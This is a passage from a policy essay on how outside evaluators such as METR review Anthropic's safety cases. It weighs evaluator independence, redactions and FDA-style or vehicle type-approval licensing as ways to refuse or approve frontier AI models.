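For the October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can no longer veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in certain categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they are justified.

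More access for outside evaluators has not led to more public evidence. In November, METR published its first high-access study, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. That is a fair safety concern, but withholding the information also suits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

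In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra thinks this would let rival companies copy safety methods that work and let independent scientists join the debate. It would also let readers judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one. Publishing the evidence is hard in practice. Because of the November redactions, readers have to take much of METR's judgement on trust.

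Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that it is not meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for financial auditors.

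METR has repeatedly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which somewhat weakens the objection about independence. The objection about authority is much harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors work inside large banks, but those supervisors answer to a government that can restrict what the bank does, while METR can only publish.

### Who can refuse

Countries recognise one another's type approvals, which weakens each authority's power to refuse a car, because a manufacturer could apply to whichever authority seems most lenient. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* reproduces a discussion from January 2026 in which Switzerland asked whether the requirements on authorities' competence also apply to those that receive another country's approval. The British representative answered that they apply only to the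 authority that grants it. A vague standard makes this problem worse because it gives a lenient authority more discretion.

Developers of frontier AI usually decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release, since neither the EU nor the United States requires an official's approval first. Developers have also become less willing to make binding commitments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic's latest safety policy for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the change was needed for flexibility. Calvin also objected that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress seemed to make it extremely hard for the government to block a model. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled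 that better.

The US export controls on Anthropic's Fable model were in effect a refusal. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that nobody knows what made the model too dangerous to release or what would have made it safe enough. Fable eventually returned with new guardrails that limit its abilities.

### When approval works

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) asks whether governments should approve frontier models the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. It defines approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. By this definition, the EU requires experiments for frontier AI but no licence, and the US requires neither.

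They warn that a simple version would suit frontier AI badly, and three of their reasons amount to conditions for approval to work.

The regulator must be able to define the product. A medicine is a particular substance, and a vehicle type has a fairly stable description, but a developer can change a model's behaviour overnight with a new instruction or tool.

The regulator must also be able to estimate the harm. Carpenter and Ezell refer to "Knightian uncertainty", where nobody can put sensible probabilities on the outcomes. A drug trial can show that a side effect occurs in about one patient in 200, but METR could offer only a best guess about misalignment, from methods it did not fully trust.

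Finally, the harm should not spread easily beyond the people who use the product. A bad medicine mostly hurts those who take it, so keeping it off the market protects them. Some harms from AI could spread much further, and could start before the model is sold. Anthropic's report claims that, for the kinds of misalignment it covers in that part of the argument, customers' use is less likely to cause a catastrophe than the company's own internal use. An untested car endangers a few people while it is still in the factory, but an AI company may already be using an untested model to write its code. If the report is right, a licence to sell comes too late to prevent much of the danger.

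*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, partly anticipated this problem. In a passage quoted by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, the paper suggests a licence to deploy a frontier model widely and "potentially to develop it as well". A licence to develop would cover internal use, but the regulator would have to decide whether to grant it before anyone could test the finished model.

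### Whether approval would come too early

The main practical objection is that nobody yet knows how to run the tests that an approval would depend on. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might undermine human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra does expect the whole industry to need common, enforced standards. But evidence has to come first, because a regulator that locked in its tests now might require every company to pass the wrong ones.

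Regulators may also lack qualified staff. An authority would have to examine something like Anthropic's 186 pages for each leading company, perhaps twice a year, and check the evidence behind them. Those companies also want to hire the few people who can do this well. An overstretched authority might approve everything. Or it might delay useful models for reasons it couldn't explain, which the Cato Institute thinks the US government has already done.

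Supporters of approval reply that waiting for the science of testing may delay that science. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies have a strong motive to produce evidence and obey the law because they can't sell without approval, while rich technology companies can treat fines as a business expense. On this view, regulators have to demand evidence before companies will produce it. The argument is persuasive for tests that companies know how to run but find expensive, such as large uplift studies. It is weaker for questions that nobody knows how to test, however much a company is willing to spend.

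Driving regulators adopted Regulation 185 without an agreed measure of scenario coverage or a minimum accuracy for simulators, and an authority can still refuse a poor safety case. Reviewing an argument takes fewer people than repeating all the experiments. Three METR researchers could tell which parts of Anthropic's safety case were weak from the company's document alone.

An authority would still find it hard to decide after reading METR's October review, because METR concluded that the risk is probably low but that the developer has not shown it. The authority should approve the model if its job is to judge the conclusion, but if its job is to judge the safety case, as Regulation 185 implies, it should refuse, even though the model is probably safe enough. It could sensibly compromise by permitting only the models METR assessed. METR's agreement depended mainly on those models' limited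 capabilities, so the developer would need a better case for the next, more capable model.
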